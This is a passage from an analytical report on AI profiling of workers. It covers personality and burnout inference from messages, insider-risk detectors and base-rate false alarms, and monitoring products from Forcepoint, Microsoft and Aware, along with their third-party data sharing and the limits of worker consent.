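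Someone who does most of their work by phone could receive a full set of scores based on very little data. ASPECT displays the number of examples for each trait, so a careful reader could notice this, but a manager who saw only the scores could not.

Participants also found that the software treated behavior that came from their jobs as personality traits. One said the "worry" in their messages was a project manager's ordinary attention to risk. Another said anyone who took their place in the same meetings would look just as dominant. The software also interpreted sarcasm literally and attributed other people's comments to a participant who had hosted the meeting.

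### When the worker changes their mind

Self-ratings are not the truth either. People forget things, judge themselves harshly or describe the person they would like to be. Shang and colleagues therefore had the employees go through the profile trait by trait, with the supporting quotations in front of them. In 411 such reviews, the employees agreed with the software 141 times and rejected its rating 142 times. In 73 reviews, or about 18%, they revised their own rating, adopting the software's in 31 cases and settling on something in between in 42. They reached no clear decision in the other 55. (Another passage of the paper puts the in-between cases at 99, which does not fit these totals.)

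One participant had written that they didn't often make people laugh, but changed their mind after reading examples of their jokes. This is a good reason to show people the evidence. But the 18% may include some employees who switched to a wrong answer because of the examples they were shown. ASPECT instructs the model to find two to five examples that *demonstrate* a trait in each batch of messages, with no instruction to look for counterexamples. Three months of anyone's messages will contain a few examples of almost any trait. Repeating the reviews with deliberately wrong scores, backed by quotations chosen in the same way, would show how readily people accept them.

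### Personality from other kinds of text

Language models make more accurate inferences when people talk freely about themselves. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (2026), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, models scored personality from spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries, and the scores matched people's self-reports about as closely as judgements by people who knew them. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what’s on your mind*, the scores also predicted stress levels, social behaviour and mental health diagnoses. *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* reports an average correlation of 0.42 between model ratings and self-reported symptoms, compared with 0.43 to 0.45 for ratings by people close to the person.

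These results show that software can detect personality in words to some degree. But they come from volunteers describing their lives, whereas an employee writing to a supplier is trying to get a delivery date. Even with a correlation of 0.42, the software would rank two people correctly on a trait only about 64% of the time.

Results from interviews were weaker. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) tested three models on transcripts of interviews in which 518 American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. No correlation between the models' ratings and the adults' questionnaire answers exceeded 0.27, and most kappa values were below 0.10. When the researchers ran one model three times on the same interviews, its ratings barely changed. A model can repeat the same mistake, so a manager who gets the same profile twice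 can't assume it is accurate.

*Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, a study of personality tests for use in organisations, found that the more a model was customised, the better its results agreed with self-reports, and that general-purpose models without extra training did worst. A vendor that customises its model might therefore improve on the figures above, but a manager who asks an ordinary chatbot about a colleague probably won't. The manager may also get no warning when the chatbot has too little to go on. Piastra and Catellani (2025), in *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, found that the model had trouble identifying whether a text was suitable or representative enough to judge from.

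### Emotion and burnout

Many tests of emotion software compare its answers with those of outside readers, so they don't show whether the readers were right. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, instead had 123 people mark which of 27 emotions their own social media posts expressed, for 729 posts in total. Five language models then labeled the same posts. When the models detected an emotion, the writer had marked it 38% of the time, averaged across emotions, and the models found half of the emotions that writers had marked. Human readers found fewer, even when they shared the writer's age group, gender and race.

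Those models are now old. *CAREBench* (2026) reports that newer ones match or beat human observers at rating how intense an emotion is and at identifying negative emotions, but still often miss hope, gratitude and inspiration. *CAREBench* did not establish whether this holds for work messages. If it does, software that scores staff morale would make a workforce look gloomier than it is.

A tool can score as highly accurate because it agrees with people who read the messages, even if those readers misjudged how the writers felt. *Cyber Exodus* (2026), a study of online cybersecurity communities, tested three ways of detecting work-related distress and found them 83% to 88% accurate on 82 posts. The study measured accuracy against the researchers' own reading of the posts, so it could not show whether the writers were actually distressed.

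Sanko, Tian and Guizani (2026), in *BurnRiSc*, could check their inferences more directly because they searched GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code, for people who had publicly said they were burnt out. Their software combines 14 signals into a monthly score and compares each person with their own past. Activity outside usual hours and the number of code changes count most towards the score. The data are real, but they are public and come from open-source projects, where many contributors are unpaid and have no manager.

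The software flagged 8 of the 10 people who later disclosed burnout, 5 to 16 months in advance. It also flagged 11 of 46 people who had neither disclosed burnout nor sharply cut their activity, although some of them may have been burnt out without saying so. The 8 out of 10 result somewhat overstates the software's accuracy, because the researchers had used the same ten people to set the weights. When they recalculated the weights leaving each person out in turn, the software still flagged 7 of the 10.

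Sanko and colleagues accept a high rate of false alarms because they expect a flag to lead only to a brief, friendly check-in. They warn against using the score to evaluate anyone, partly because people who knew it affected their standing might hide the signs.

### Simulated employees

The evidence is thinnest for software that predicts how staff will react to company policies. *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy*, which proposes testing reorganisations on replicas of real employees, contains no accuracy figures. Its authors, Sumer Vaid and Ashley Whillans of Harvard Business School, say that such replicas should first have to reproduce the known effects of past policy changes. They recommend using simulations to narrow the options before a real pilot. They also expect a bias in who agrees to take part. If employees who trust management are more likely to consent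 to having a replica, a policy that works well on the replicas may go badly with everyone else.

*Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* provides some indirect evidence from real but mostly old email. One archive covers 149 people at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The other contains ten years of messages from the IETF, which develops technical standards for the internet. The researchers gave each simulated person a professional profile and up to 32 days of message history. The individual emails were plausible, but the simulated people started fewer and fewer conversations until activity died out. The simulation was also worse than a randomly rewired version of the real network at reproducing how many relationships ran in both directions, with an error of 0.44 compared with 0.17.

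Feeding in real messages from 10% of the people kept the conversations going, but the simulated people then wrote too much. The researchers suspect that this comes from training language models to be helpful. Adding a statistical model of when each person is usually active reduced the error to 0.11, so better methods can fix some of these faults. The study didn't look at reactions to company policies, but staff discuss a reorganisation with each other before they make up their minds, so a simulation that gets those conversations wrong could easily get the reaction wrong too.

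### Insider-risk detection

Insider-risk detection software scores employees for signs of data theft, sabotage or rule-breaking. Employers rarely release the records researchers need to test it, for privacy and legal reasons (Yu, Ma and colleagues, *Chimera*, 2025). Most researchers therefore use data from simulated companies, most often a dataset called CERT. One version has 1,000 simulated employees, and its designers planted abnormal activity for 70 of them (*Insight-LLM*, 2025).

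Detectors do extremely well on CERT, where Yu and colleagues report an average F1 score of 0.99. F1 combines the share of threats found with the share of alarms that were right, and its maximum is 1. On Yu and colleagues' own, more varied simulation, the average fell to 0.83. A change of email style can lower scores much further. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) reports that an email detector tuned on the Enron archive scored zero on a different collection, then 0.974 after retraining on that collection. A good result at one company is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work at another.

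Attacks have been even harder to detect in real records. The system in Canale's *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) caught 61% of attacks in a simulated technology company, including attacks by insiders, with about six false alarms a day. On one set of real login records, with attacks staged by testers, his detectors found the attackers only once without exceeding ten false alarms a day. The comparison is a little unfair because the simulation had 35 kinds of records and the real data had only one.

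In *OrgForge-IT*, Flynt (2026) tested ten language models on an invented company over 51 days. In the main test, all ten identified both wrongdoers, a disgruntled employee and one who was stealing data. Before any wrongdoing began, most of the models raised suspicions about one of 48 innocent employees, while Llama 3.3 70B raised them about 39, or 81%.

The test also included a victim, a colleague named Chris whom the data thief called in a phone scam. Someone then logged in to Chris's account from an unfamiliar device at a residential address. Chris's normal work continued on his usual devices the same day, which suggested that someone else was using his account. All ten models connected the call to the login, but only Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2 cleared Chris. The other eight classed him as suspicious or a likely threat.

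### One flag in twelve

Even a very accurate detector will mostly flag innocent people if offenders are rare. If 10 of a company's 10,000 staff are stealing data, a detector that catches 90% of offenders and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag 9 offenders and about 100 innocent people.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Innocent staff | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |
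| Total | about 109 | about 9,891 | 10,000 |

Of about 109 flags, only 9, or about 8%, are correct. The detector wrongly flags just 1% of innocent people, but there are 9,990 of them, so about 100 flags are false. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%.

Researchers call the failure to allow for this the base-rate fallacy. It has been known in computer security since at least 2000, when Stefan Axelsson published a paper on it (cited in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, 2026). The fallacy also makes test results look better than they should. In the CERT company, where 7% of the staff are offenders, the same detector would produce 63 correct flags and about 9 false ones, so 87% of its flags would be right.

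*An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) reports a test on synthetic logs, with 4 threats hidden among 381 normal entries. The models found all four threats but also wrongly flagged slightly more than 10% of the normal entries, which is about 40 false alarms, or ten for every real threat.

The period that a rate covers also matters. If the 1% applies to each month and different people trigger the alarm each time, the company will wrongly flag about 1,200 people in a year. With a rolling profile, the software also reassesses the same person repeatedly, and each assessment could be wrong.

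### What human review depends on

Defenders of these systems reply that a flag only shows a human investigator where to look and doesn't establish guilt. The detector in the example is very useful for this purpose. It narrows 10,000 people to 109, including nine of the ten offenders. An investigator would have to examine about 1,000 employees picked at random to find one offender, but only about 12 of those flagged. Doctors use screening tests in the same way, following up a positive result with a better test.

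The reply works only if the investigator has time to review each flag properly. Canale argues that analysts' attention, not computing power, limits what a security team can catch. If each case took four hours, an invented but modest figure, one person would need 436 hours, or about eleven working weeks, to review 109 flags. An investigator who has only two days to clear the list will have to trust the score.

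The investigator's review also needs evidence that the score did not include. An investigator who reads only the software's summary of Chris's strange login will probably reach the same conclusion as the eight models. A phone call to Chris might settle the matter in minutes. A fuller investigation could mean reading the private messages of about 100 innocent people, which would intrude on their privacy even if the review correctly cleared them all.

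Employers can require more evidence before the software flags someone, but they may then miss more offenders. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) analyses decoys that employers set up to catch malicious insiders. With a fixed set-up, waiting for more suspicious acts reduces false accusations. That advantage can disappear once the employer adjusts the number of decoys and the length of monitoring to catch the same share of offenders as before. The best threshold then depends on how much harm the employer assigns to a missed offender and to a false accusation, and the falsely accused employee might weigh the two quite differently.

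Finally, the reviewer has to hear from the person concerned. The employees who tested ASPECT rejected about a third of its ratings, often for reasons a reviewer could not have learned from the messages, such as a joke between friends or the demands of their role.

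## What deployed products collect, infer and share

Outsiders can rarely examine a profiling product while an employer is using it, but vendors can be surprisingly frank in the manuals, training videos and brochures they publish. In *Employees as Risks*, Christl (2024) used these materials to work out what security and compliance software from Forcepoint and Microsoft can record and infer about employees. Christl works for Cracked Labs, a research institute in Vienna, and a fund of the Vienna Chamber of Labour, which represents employees, supported the project.

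Christl did not test the software or observe its use inside any company. A manual is good evidence that a feature exists, but the feature may work less well than the vendor says, and a customer may never switch it on. Christl acknowledges that it remains "largely unclear" how employers configure and use these systems.

### Forcepoint's list of suspicious behaviour

Forcepoint is an American security company that belonged to the defence contractor Raytheon until 2020. Its behavioural analytics product could take in emails, chats, transcribed phone calls, web searches, file activity, print logs, door-badge records and performance reviews. The company's brochures also mention public records of criminal history and financial distress.

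The software scored particular behaviours, then combined those scores into "scenarios", such as data theft or "negative workplace behavior". It combined the scenario scores into one risk score per person. Analysts could compare an employee's scenario scores with the department's average and the employee's own past scores. A ranked list showed the most suspicious employees of the last 24 hours, by name unless the employer chose to display pseudonyms.

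Some of the behaviours, such as moving unusual amounts of data out of the network, are ordinary security concerns, but many are not. The table's last column gives invented cases that could plausibly raise the same score.

| Forcepoint's model | What the company says it detects | An innocent case |
|---|---|---|
| Flight risk | Signs of leaving, such as emailing a CV | A manager forwards a candidate's CV |
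| Financial distress | Messages that suggest money trouble | An accounts clerk chases a customer's debt |
| Recipient cardinality | Contact with fewer colleagues than the employee's baseline | An engineer spends two weeks finishing a report |
| Corporate disengagement | Little use of the company's core systems | An employee attends a long training course |
| Whistleblowing | Contact with the media and a willingness to leak | A press officer answers a journalist |

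Better accuracy would help in the first four cases, but it could make the whistleblowing case worse, because a correct score might expose someone who is reporting a crime by the employer.

Some of the technology was also cruder than the names suggest. The software detected "negative sentiment" with a keyword filter, using a list of words that employers could edit, and the results fed into a personal score. Forcepoint's own list included "anger", "disappointed" and "mockery", so a support agent who reported that a customer was disappointed could match it.

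In Forcepoint's promotional video, an employer suspects an airport employee of drug trafficking. The employee has searched for how to package drugs and get them through airport security, and his badge has failed to open a door. The software also labels one of his emails "financial risk communication" and "trafficking logistics" because it contains words such as "debt" and "package". On their own, these labels would be very weak evidence, since plenty of people at an airport write about packages, but they look convincing after the searches.

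Forcepoint recommended monitoring all employees. Its separate web filter classified visits to sites about abortion, health, religion and worker organisations as "productivity loss", so a log meant to show wasted time could also reveal a pregnancy or an interest in joining a union.

These details describe products on sale up to late 2023. Forcepoint then sold its government security business, which took the name Everfox. By August 2024, Everfox appeared to be the company selling the analytics and insider-threat systems.

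### How a bad review starts the scoring at Microsoft

Microsoft's equivalent is part of Purview, a set of compliance tools for organisations that use Microsoft 365. For most office workers, it matters more than Forcepoint's product because so many employers already keep their email, documents and meetings on Microsoft's systems.

An employer can set Purview's insider-risk tool to score employees only after a triggering event, such as a resignation, a demotion or a poor performance review. The employer first switches on a policy, for example one against data leaks by "disgruntled" employees. When the tool detects a triggering event, which it can import from the personnel system, it starts scoring what that person does with files, printers, USB drives, email and other systems. If the score is high enough, an analyst receives an alert and can open a case.

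Microsoft reasons that people who steal data often do so around a stressful event at work, and that narrowing the search to employees who have had one is less intrusive than scoring the whole staff. But under this policy, a manager's low rating, even an unfair one, can expose an employee to extra surveillance.

Christl describes two cases from Microsoft's demonstrations. In the first, an employee who was about to leave had a risk score of 91 out of 100. A timeline listed 25 of the employee's activities over several months, including copying and printing files, emailing outsiders and using "offensive language". In the second, the employee's score was only 25, but the investigator could still see which websites the employee had visited, including gambling sites and "cult websites".

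For closer investigation, an employer can turn on screen recording for selected people. Purview can also lower an employee's permissions automatically. If the employee's risk level rises, other Microsoft software can stop them from copying sensitive files or opening certain applications. This is an *automated decision*, meaning one about a worker that software makes or substantially shapes. A false alarm could interrupt someone's work before anyone has looked at the evidence.

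Sentinel, Microsoft's broader security product, can receive alerts from Purview and search up to seven years of past records. Employers can also use it to put particular employees on watch lists. Microsoft says Sentinel might help establish, for example, whether a suspicious user is a "disgruntled employee who just got passed over for a promotion".

### Reading messages

A companion tool in Purview analyses employees' email, Teams chats, documents, images and meeting transcripts. Through a partner company, it can also collect WhatsApp and Signal messages from phones. In 2024, Microsoft supplied 59 ready-made classifiers, which are models that sort text or images into categories. Some identify harmless types of document, such as meeting notes. Others screen for harassment, bribery, threats or corporate sabotage.

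In 2022, Microsoft announced a "leavers" classifier to detect messages in which people said they intended to quit. After public criticism, the company said it would not introduce it "at this time". Christl points out that employers can easily build a similar classifier themselves, because Purview lets them train one on as few as 50 examples.

Employers have good reasons to analyse some messages. Banks have legal duties to detect insider trading, and an employee who is being harassed may want the employer to notice. Christl accepts that monitoring can be legitimate for some purposes and groups of employees, but he objects to the breadth of the system, because Microsoft recommends covering all employees for harassment and discrimination, and employers can then use the same system for many other purposes.

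Microsoft's design also encourages customers to turn on more monitoring. Its compliance dashboard awarded up to 12 points for setting up the insider-risk tool and up to 9 for monitoring communications. In one demonstration, a preliminary scan of 23,000 employees found "potential data leak activities" by 1.3% of them (about 300 people), and the software recommended a policy to monitor such activity continuously. The scan reported only totals, so nobody had yet checked whether any of the 300 had done anything wrong.

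### What Purview offers now

Microsoft's product still has the main features that Christl described. As of July 2025, Microsoft's policy templates list poor reviews, demotions and performance improvement plans among the events that can start the scoring of "risky users". Messages that might be threatening, harassing or discriminatory can also start it, and nobody has to review the message alert first. If the classifier wrongly flags a joke or a quotation, the employee can come under scrutiny before anyone has checked the message.

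Microsoft has also extended the scoring to AI use. One template covers visits to generative AI websites, as well as prompts and answers in Microsoft's Copilot that contain sensitive information. A roadmap entry (Microsoft, 2025), marked as launched by February 2026, describes the addition of prompts with "risky intent". Employers have an obvious reason to stop staff from pasting customer records into a chatbot, but intent is another inference, because a question doesn't establish why the employee asked it.

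In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced a panel that would recommend additional insider-risk policies to administrators. The rollout was due to finish in late July. Like the points on the compliance dashboard, the panel draws attention to what an employer has not yet switched on.

Microsoft's *Get started with insider risk management* describes several safeguards. The software replaces users' names with pseudonyms by default, limits what each type of administrator can see and logs what they do. An employer can also have different people request and approve screen recording, although one of the roles allows the same person to do both. But an employer can turn the pseudonyms off, and an investigator will eventually need a name to act on a case.

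On the same page, Microsoft requires customers to acknowledge that an administrator can calculate insights about a person's "behavior, character, or performance" and share them within the organisation. Customers must also carry out their own full investigation and "not just rely on" the software. Human review is therefore a condition of use, but the employer decides how long an investigator spends on each case.

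### Ordinary office software and Aware

Privacy International's 2022 investigation of Office 365 covered the dashboards that administrators see and drew on research by Demetris Demetriades, a computer science graduate of University College London. The general productivity reports showed only totals, although a manager in a very small company might guess who was behind them. On the Teams administration page, however, an administrator could select a user and see their time spent on calls, the number of messages they had exchanged and the number of group and one-to-one meetings they had attended.

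These figures are metadata about activity, and the dashboard does not infer mood or loyalty from them. The service generates them as it runs, so a worker who checks a laptop for monitoring software would find nothing unusual. The investigation established what administrators could see in 2022, but it did not establish how many looked.

Aware's products, by contrast, analyse the content of workplace messages. According to a February 2024 CNBC report, Delta Air Lines said it used them to gather feedback by following trends and sentiment, and to keep records for legal purposes. AstraZeneca said it used Aware's search tool for legal investigations but not the analytics that measure sentiment or toxicity. A company's name on a vendor's client list is therefore poor evidence that the company profiles its staff.

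Aware's analytics leave out names, but its chief executive told CNBC that the search tool could identify individuals under conditions the client had set in advance, for example after an extreme threat. How much group-level reporting protects employees therefore depends on which of Aware's products a client uses and how it sets them up.

### Nine monitoring platforms and their outside recipients

The strongest technical evidence concerns what vendors do with workers' data. In *Workplace Monitoring Platforms Are Sharing Your Data*, Kaplan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested nine widely used platforms: Apploye, Buddy Punch, Deputy, Desklog, Hubstaff, Monitask, Time Doctor 2, VeriClock and When I Work. The team came from Northeastern, Vanderbilt, Columbia and the University of California, Berkeley, and included former officials of two American consumer protection agencies.

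The researchers signed up to each service as an employer, set it up for workers and then logged in as an employee. They used a program called HTTP Toolkit to intercept the internet traffic from the platforms' desktop and mobile apps, according to Northeastern Global News' *Workers’ information shared with third-party companies, new research reveals* (2026). This let them see the apps sending data to outside companies without relying on the vendors' descriptions.

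All nine platforms sent identifying details, such as names, email addresses and the employer's name, to outside companies. The recipients included Facebook, Google, Microsoft and the mobile advertising company AppLovin. The study's website, *Workplace monitoring platforms are sharing your data* (2026), reports 121 distinct instances. Of these, 104 occurred in web browsers and 39 in mobile apps, so 22 must have occurred in both.

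The 121 instances are flows of data from the researchers' test accounts, not people affected or leaked messages. Of these, 76 involved managers' accounts and 45 involved ordinary workers' accounts. Some of the marketing tools may be there because a manager who signs up for software is a potential customer. It is harder to justify sending an advertising company the details of an employee who had no say in choosing the product.

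The platforms also sent information about online activity, such as device details, IP addresses and pages visited, to 145 outside domains. Each platform contacted between 14 and 54 of them. Northeastern University's announcement of the study referred to "hundreds of outside data brokers and big tech companies", which is more than these figures support. Some of the domains, such as google.com and googletagmanager.com, belong to the same company, and others provide ordinary services such as payments.

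Tracking code on a web page usually reports visits to that page. "Pages visited" may therefore mean pages of the monitoring service, not everything a worker reads online. These records can still show when someone is at work and which device they use. Adding an email address reveals more, because data brokers sell services that match it to a name, home address and phone number. The researchers did not trace what the recipients did with the data.

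Only two of the nine companies, Hubstaff and Time Doctor, named the outside recipients in their public documents, and the tests found recipients that were missing from both lists. Time Doctor objected in a statement quoted in TechYes' *Bossware employer surveillance*, saying that the recipients were documented suppliers or standard marketing tools and that none received data from its monitoring features. The published findings don't contradict the claim about monitoring features, since they concern identities and online activity, not screenshots or keystrokes. Deputy told the researchers that it shared only the minimum data necessary and that most of it could not identify anyone.

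Three of the nine platforms had features that could track a worker's precise location at any time, even with the app in the background. Three could require access to a phone's motion sensors before a worker clocked in. The study showed only that employers could turn these features on. The data sharing happened during the tests, so the evidence for it is much stronger.

The study does not show that any of the nine platforms built behavioural profiles, and most of what they sell is conventional monitoring. The study also leaves out software that large employers write for themselves. *Worker's Data Should Not be a Business Asset*, a follow-up post by the study's lead, warns that its proposed rules may not fully cover data that employers collect and use directly.

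### Workers' accounts from California

Technical tests can't show how managers act on the data. *Bossware Comes to California*, which the UC Berkeley Labor Center published in October 2026 with a coalition of research and labour organisations, examines this through the experiences of 25 workers. Lansing (2026) reports in *Are You Sure You’re Not Being Surveilled At Work?* that they came from health care, warehousing, software engineering, cleaning, sanitation and hospitality. *Bossware Comes to California* also names dozens of monitoring products.

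Some of the systems collected data outside working hours or gathered biometric information, such as facial features and voice characteristics. Víctor Sánchez, who directs one of the coalition's organisations, told Lansing that the secret tracking of workers' emotions was among the most frightening things they had learned. He also described workers who lost their jobs and could not find out whom to appeal to, even if the software was wrong about them.

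The report concludes that such monitoring is widespread across industries. Its 25 accounts can show that it occurs in many kinds of work, but not what share of workers it affects, and people with bad experiences may be more willing to talk. The coalition also campaigns for tighter rules. It wants employers, not algorithms, to make decisions about workers, with a right of appeal, and workers to be able to see and correct their data. It also calls for a ban on intrusive and harmful uses, and for protections that all workers can enforce.

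Wilneida Negrón of the nonprofit Coworker said in Fortune's *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you* (2026) that many employers use surveillance tools openly and involve employee boards in reviewing them. She added that others score and rank staff in ways workers cannot see.

### How many employers use these tools

The most recent US figure, from a 2025 survey by ExpressVPN, is that about 78% of employers use "online monitoring tools". ExpressVPN sells software for hiding internet activity, so it benefits if people worry about being watched. The category is also broad enough to include both an employer that records login times and one that scores every employee's messages for signs of disloyalty.

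Independent figures are scarce. Bernhardt, Kresge and Feng (2023), in *Response to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*, noted that American business surveys did not directly measure how common worker monitoring was. Any figure also depends heavily on the definition used. Mac, Yelin and colleagues, in *Exposure to Workplace Surveillance among California Workers*, define surveillance as any instance of an employer tracking and recording an employee's actions, which would include a punch clock.

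| Figure | What it counts | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| About 78% of US employers, 2025 | Any online monitoring tool | ExpressVPN, a privacy software company |
| 8 of the 10 largest private US employers, 2022 | Tracking of individual productivity | The New York Times |
| More than 1 million devices, by 2024 | Computers under Forcepoint's insider-threat system | Forcepoint |
| More than 3 million employees, 2024 | People whose messages Aware held | Aware |

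The first two rows mostly concern activity. Only Aware's figure is specifically about message content, and it is the vendor's own count of the people in its data, whether or not an employer profiled them. Aware also has a reason to make its customer base look large. None of the four figures can be converted into a share of employers that build behavioural profiles.

Analysing words is not always profiling, either. Burger King announced in 2026 that it would put an AI assistant called Patty in restaurant headsets, where it would check whether cashiers say please and thank you, according to KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026). The software analyses what cashiers say but applies the same fixed rule to everyone. A survey question about "AI that analyses employees' speech" would group Patty with a system that looks for employees who plan to resign.

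A better survey would ask employers separately whether they log activity, analyse message content or keep a score for each person. Vendors could answer some of these questions from their own records. Microsoft, for instance, could publish how many of its customers have an active policy for "risky users" and how many employees those policies cover.

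## Whether workers can consent, and what privacy they keep

Employers defend profiling by arguing that the business needs it and that the workers agreed to it. The argument from business need is stronger than critics often allow, but the argument from consent is much weaker than a signed form makes it seem.

### The employer's case

The employer owns the laptops, accounts and software, and answers to clients for what happens on them. Wolters Kluwer's *Crossroads of Labour Law and Data Protection* notes that labour law has historically assumed that employers organise and control work to some extent, so the dispute is over what they may control.

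Some of that control is compulsory. Christl, a critic of these products, accepts that organisations must protect themselves against cyberattacks, data loss and crime, and that the law requires this in several ways. Insider theft can also hurt people outside the company, such as clients who lose control of their information when a salesperson copies the client database before joining a competitor. Comparing the salesperson's activity with a baseline could expose the copying if they opened 4,000 files in one evening instead of the usual 30.

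AI assistants may also do better when they know how people work, although the X-SYNTH sales test did not make clear how much the profile itself contributed. Written profiles might also be fairer than managers' existing judgments of staff, which rest on half-remembered conversations and which nobody can inspect, because a worker could inspect a profile if the employer allowed it.

These are good reasons, but each supports a fairly narrow practice. An archive satisfies a duty to keep records without scoring anyone. Detecting theft requires data on file transfers but seldom on mood. An assistant can learn how a worker writes without showing the results to the worker's manager. Ownership doesn't justify going further, just as owning the toilets doesn't entitle an employer to film in them. Christl adds that an employer may have grounds to watch a server administrator closely, because an attacker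 could do great damage with the administrator's account, but those grounds don't extend to the whole staff.

### Refusing an employer

In *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?* (2023), Chowdhary, Suh and colleagues asked 15 people to imagine that their employer had introduced Amellio, an invented wellbeing app. It would collect data from their work device and a wearable sensor, then give them insights about their wellbeing. In the scenario, using the app was optional, but managers encouraged it. The participants discussed whether agreeing to Amellio would be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific, five criteria that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, uses for sexual consent.

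Several participants doubted that consent would be freely given, since workers might agree to avoid disappointing a manager or losing their job. The researchers also proposed a meeting in which workers could raise concerns with their manager and one of the app's developers. One participant said that attending would mean "outing yourself as someone with concerns". Workers may also have to disclose private information in order to object to its collection. Another participant had concerns but would not take them to a manager, because the conversation might reveal that the participant was autistic.

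Not everyone agreed. One software developer thought the request would be fine if the employer made it to all staff. The group was small, highly educated and mostly from technology companies, and Amellio did not exist. The study is therefore good evidence of the kinds of pressure workers may feel, but not of how many feel it.

Pressure alone doesn't make consent worthless. Every job has terms people would rather not accept, and a nurse who agrees to night shifts has still agreed, even if refusing would have cost them the job. But unlike the nurse, who knows what a night shift is, a worker who agrees to profiling can't know what the software will conclude or who will ask for its conclusions.

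Employers could also make it easier to refuse. The participants suggested that workers should have to opt in, that refusing should carry no penalty, and that managers should not know who had signed up. The study did not test these ideas. They suit a wellbeing app or a writing assistant, which can work for some employees and not others, but not security software, because a thief could opt out. An employer has to justify that software on its merits, whether or not staff have consented to it. In Europe, regulators and worker representatives have long considered consent an unsuitable basis for processing employees' data, according to Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Bargaining over Workers' Data Rights*.

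### Notice and later questions

Suppose an employer tells its staff in January that it will analyse their activity to improve an AI assistant. In October, a director asks the same system which employees are likely to resign before the company pays its bonuses. The employer has collected no new kinds of data, but nobody who read the January notice agreed to this use of it.

Clearer wording would not have helped. The privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum argued in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011) that even improved notices assume people can understand all the relevant facts when they agree. In *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (2014), Barocas and Nissenbaum added that much of the value of large datasets lies in uses nobody has anticipated, so a company can't describe them in advance. They also argued that even for known uses, a notice short enough to read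 omits details that matter, while a complete one would confuse even an expert.

The raw data behind a profile also makes meaningful consent harder. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) argues that consent to the capture of signals such as mouse clicks "makes a mockery of choice", because people can't tell what a click means until someone interprets it. Similarly, a worker who agrees to let software record how long documents stay open can't easily tell what those times will be taken to show.

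The employer could ask for consent again before each new use, which would have caught the director's question in October. But one participant in the Amellio study compared repeated requests to website cookie notices, which people learn to accept or reject without reading. An employer could instead publish a short list of permitted questions and block all others. Workers would then have something definite to agree to, but the employer would lose the flexibility that makes language models attractive.

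Function creep often begins with a purpose that few people would oppose. In *Monitoring Employees' Workplace Performance through AI Workplace Health, Safety and Wellbeing Tools*, Ballot Jones compares two smart caps for construction workers. Wenco's SmartCap measures brain activity to prevent accidents caused by fatigue. WakeCap records workers' activity and location, and its maker advertises "profit-impacting" data. Ballot Jones thinks SmartCap could probably produce similar data. Another company, Intenseye, analyses footage from existing security cameras for hazards. In its policy, Intenseye tells customers that they may need to add "ensuring occupational health and safety" to the stated purposes of their cameras.

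Ballot Jones relied on public sources, mainly vendors' own websites, and found no proven case of an employer secretly reusing data from these products, though she acknowledges that such cases would be hard to establish. Reuse can also be harmless or even helpful, for example when a security log clears someone of an accusation. Function creep is therefore a good reason to make the employer justify each new use separately, but not to forbid every new use. Ballot Jones wants employers to restrict each tool to a legitimate purpose, with that purpose weighed against the tool's effect on privacy and the evidence that it works.

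Barocas and Nissenbaum find a useful model in medical research. Patients sign a consent form only after a review board has decided that the possible benefits justify the risks. In a workplace equivalent, someone other than the employer would decide whether the profile should exist before anyone asks workers whether they want to take part.

### Conclusions from harmless messages

Over three weeks, an employee might move three morning meetings, turn down a work trip in May and ask a colleague whether the new office chairs are adjustable. None of these messages is private, but together they might suggest that the employee is pregnant or has a bad back. Another employee might write to people in four departments, look up the overtime policy and book a meeting room for 6 p.m., which could mean they are organizing a union drive or a social event.

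Barocas and Nissenbaum describe the best-known real case, in which the American retailer Target studied the purchases of customers who had joined its baby shower registry. Target then looked for similar purchases by other customers to find those who were probably pregnant, though they had never told the company.

Companies defend such inferences by saying they already hold the data lawfully and are free to analyze it. This argument has some merit, because an attentive manager might also notice the moved meetings and wonder about them, and nobody would call that a violation of privacy. But a manager sees only a few messages and forgets most of them, while software can search everyone's messages for the same pattern.

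Nissenbaum replies that permission to hold harmless data isn't permission to infer something sensitive from it. She argues that a conclusion about someone's health should be judged by the norms for health information, even if software derived it from shopping or exercise data. On this view, an employer that may not ask an employee whether she is pregnant shouldn't be able to infer it from her data either.

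An inference can do just as much harm when it is wrong. If a manager passes over the employee with the bad back for a promotion because the software suggested a pregnancy, that person still loses the promotion. Inferences about union sympathy can also harm workers. The Council of Europe's *Freedom of Expression; Freedom of Assembly and Association* explains that, under the European Convention on Human Rights, workers should be free to join a union or not without sanctions or disincentives. A list of likely supporters makes it easier for an employer to apply such pressure before anyone has joined. Christl warns that employers could quite easily set up the products he studied to detect workplace organising or complaints about working conditions.

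### People who never agreed

A supplier emails one of the employer's buyers to say that a delivery will be late because she is having chemotherapy. The buyer may have agreed to profiling, but the supplier has not, and probably doesn't know about it. The data used to profile the buyer now includes the supplier's illness. The software may also profile the supplier herself by combining her messages to several of the employer's staff.

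The employer can reply that anyone who writes to a work address takes the risk that someone else will read the email, since the buyer could forward it to a colleague. But the buyer would be deciding about one message, and might well leave out the part about the illness. The software could discard everything that other people wrote, but that would make much of the rest unintelligible, because a reply such as "Yes, go ahead" means little without the question.

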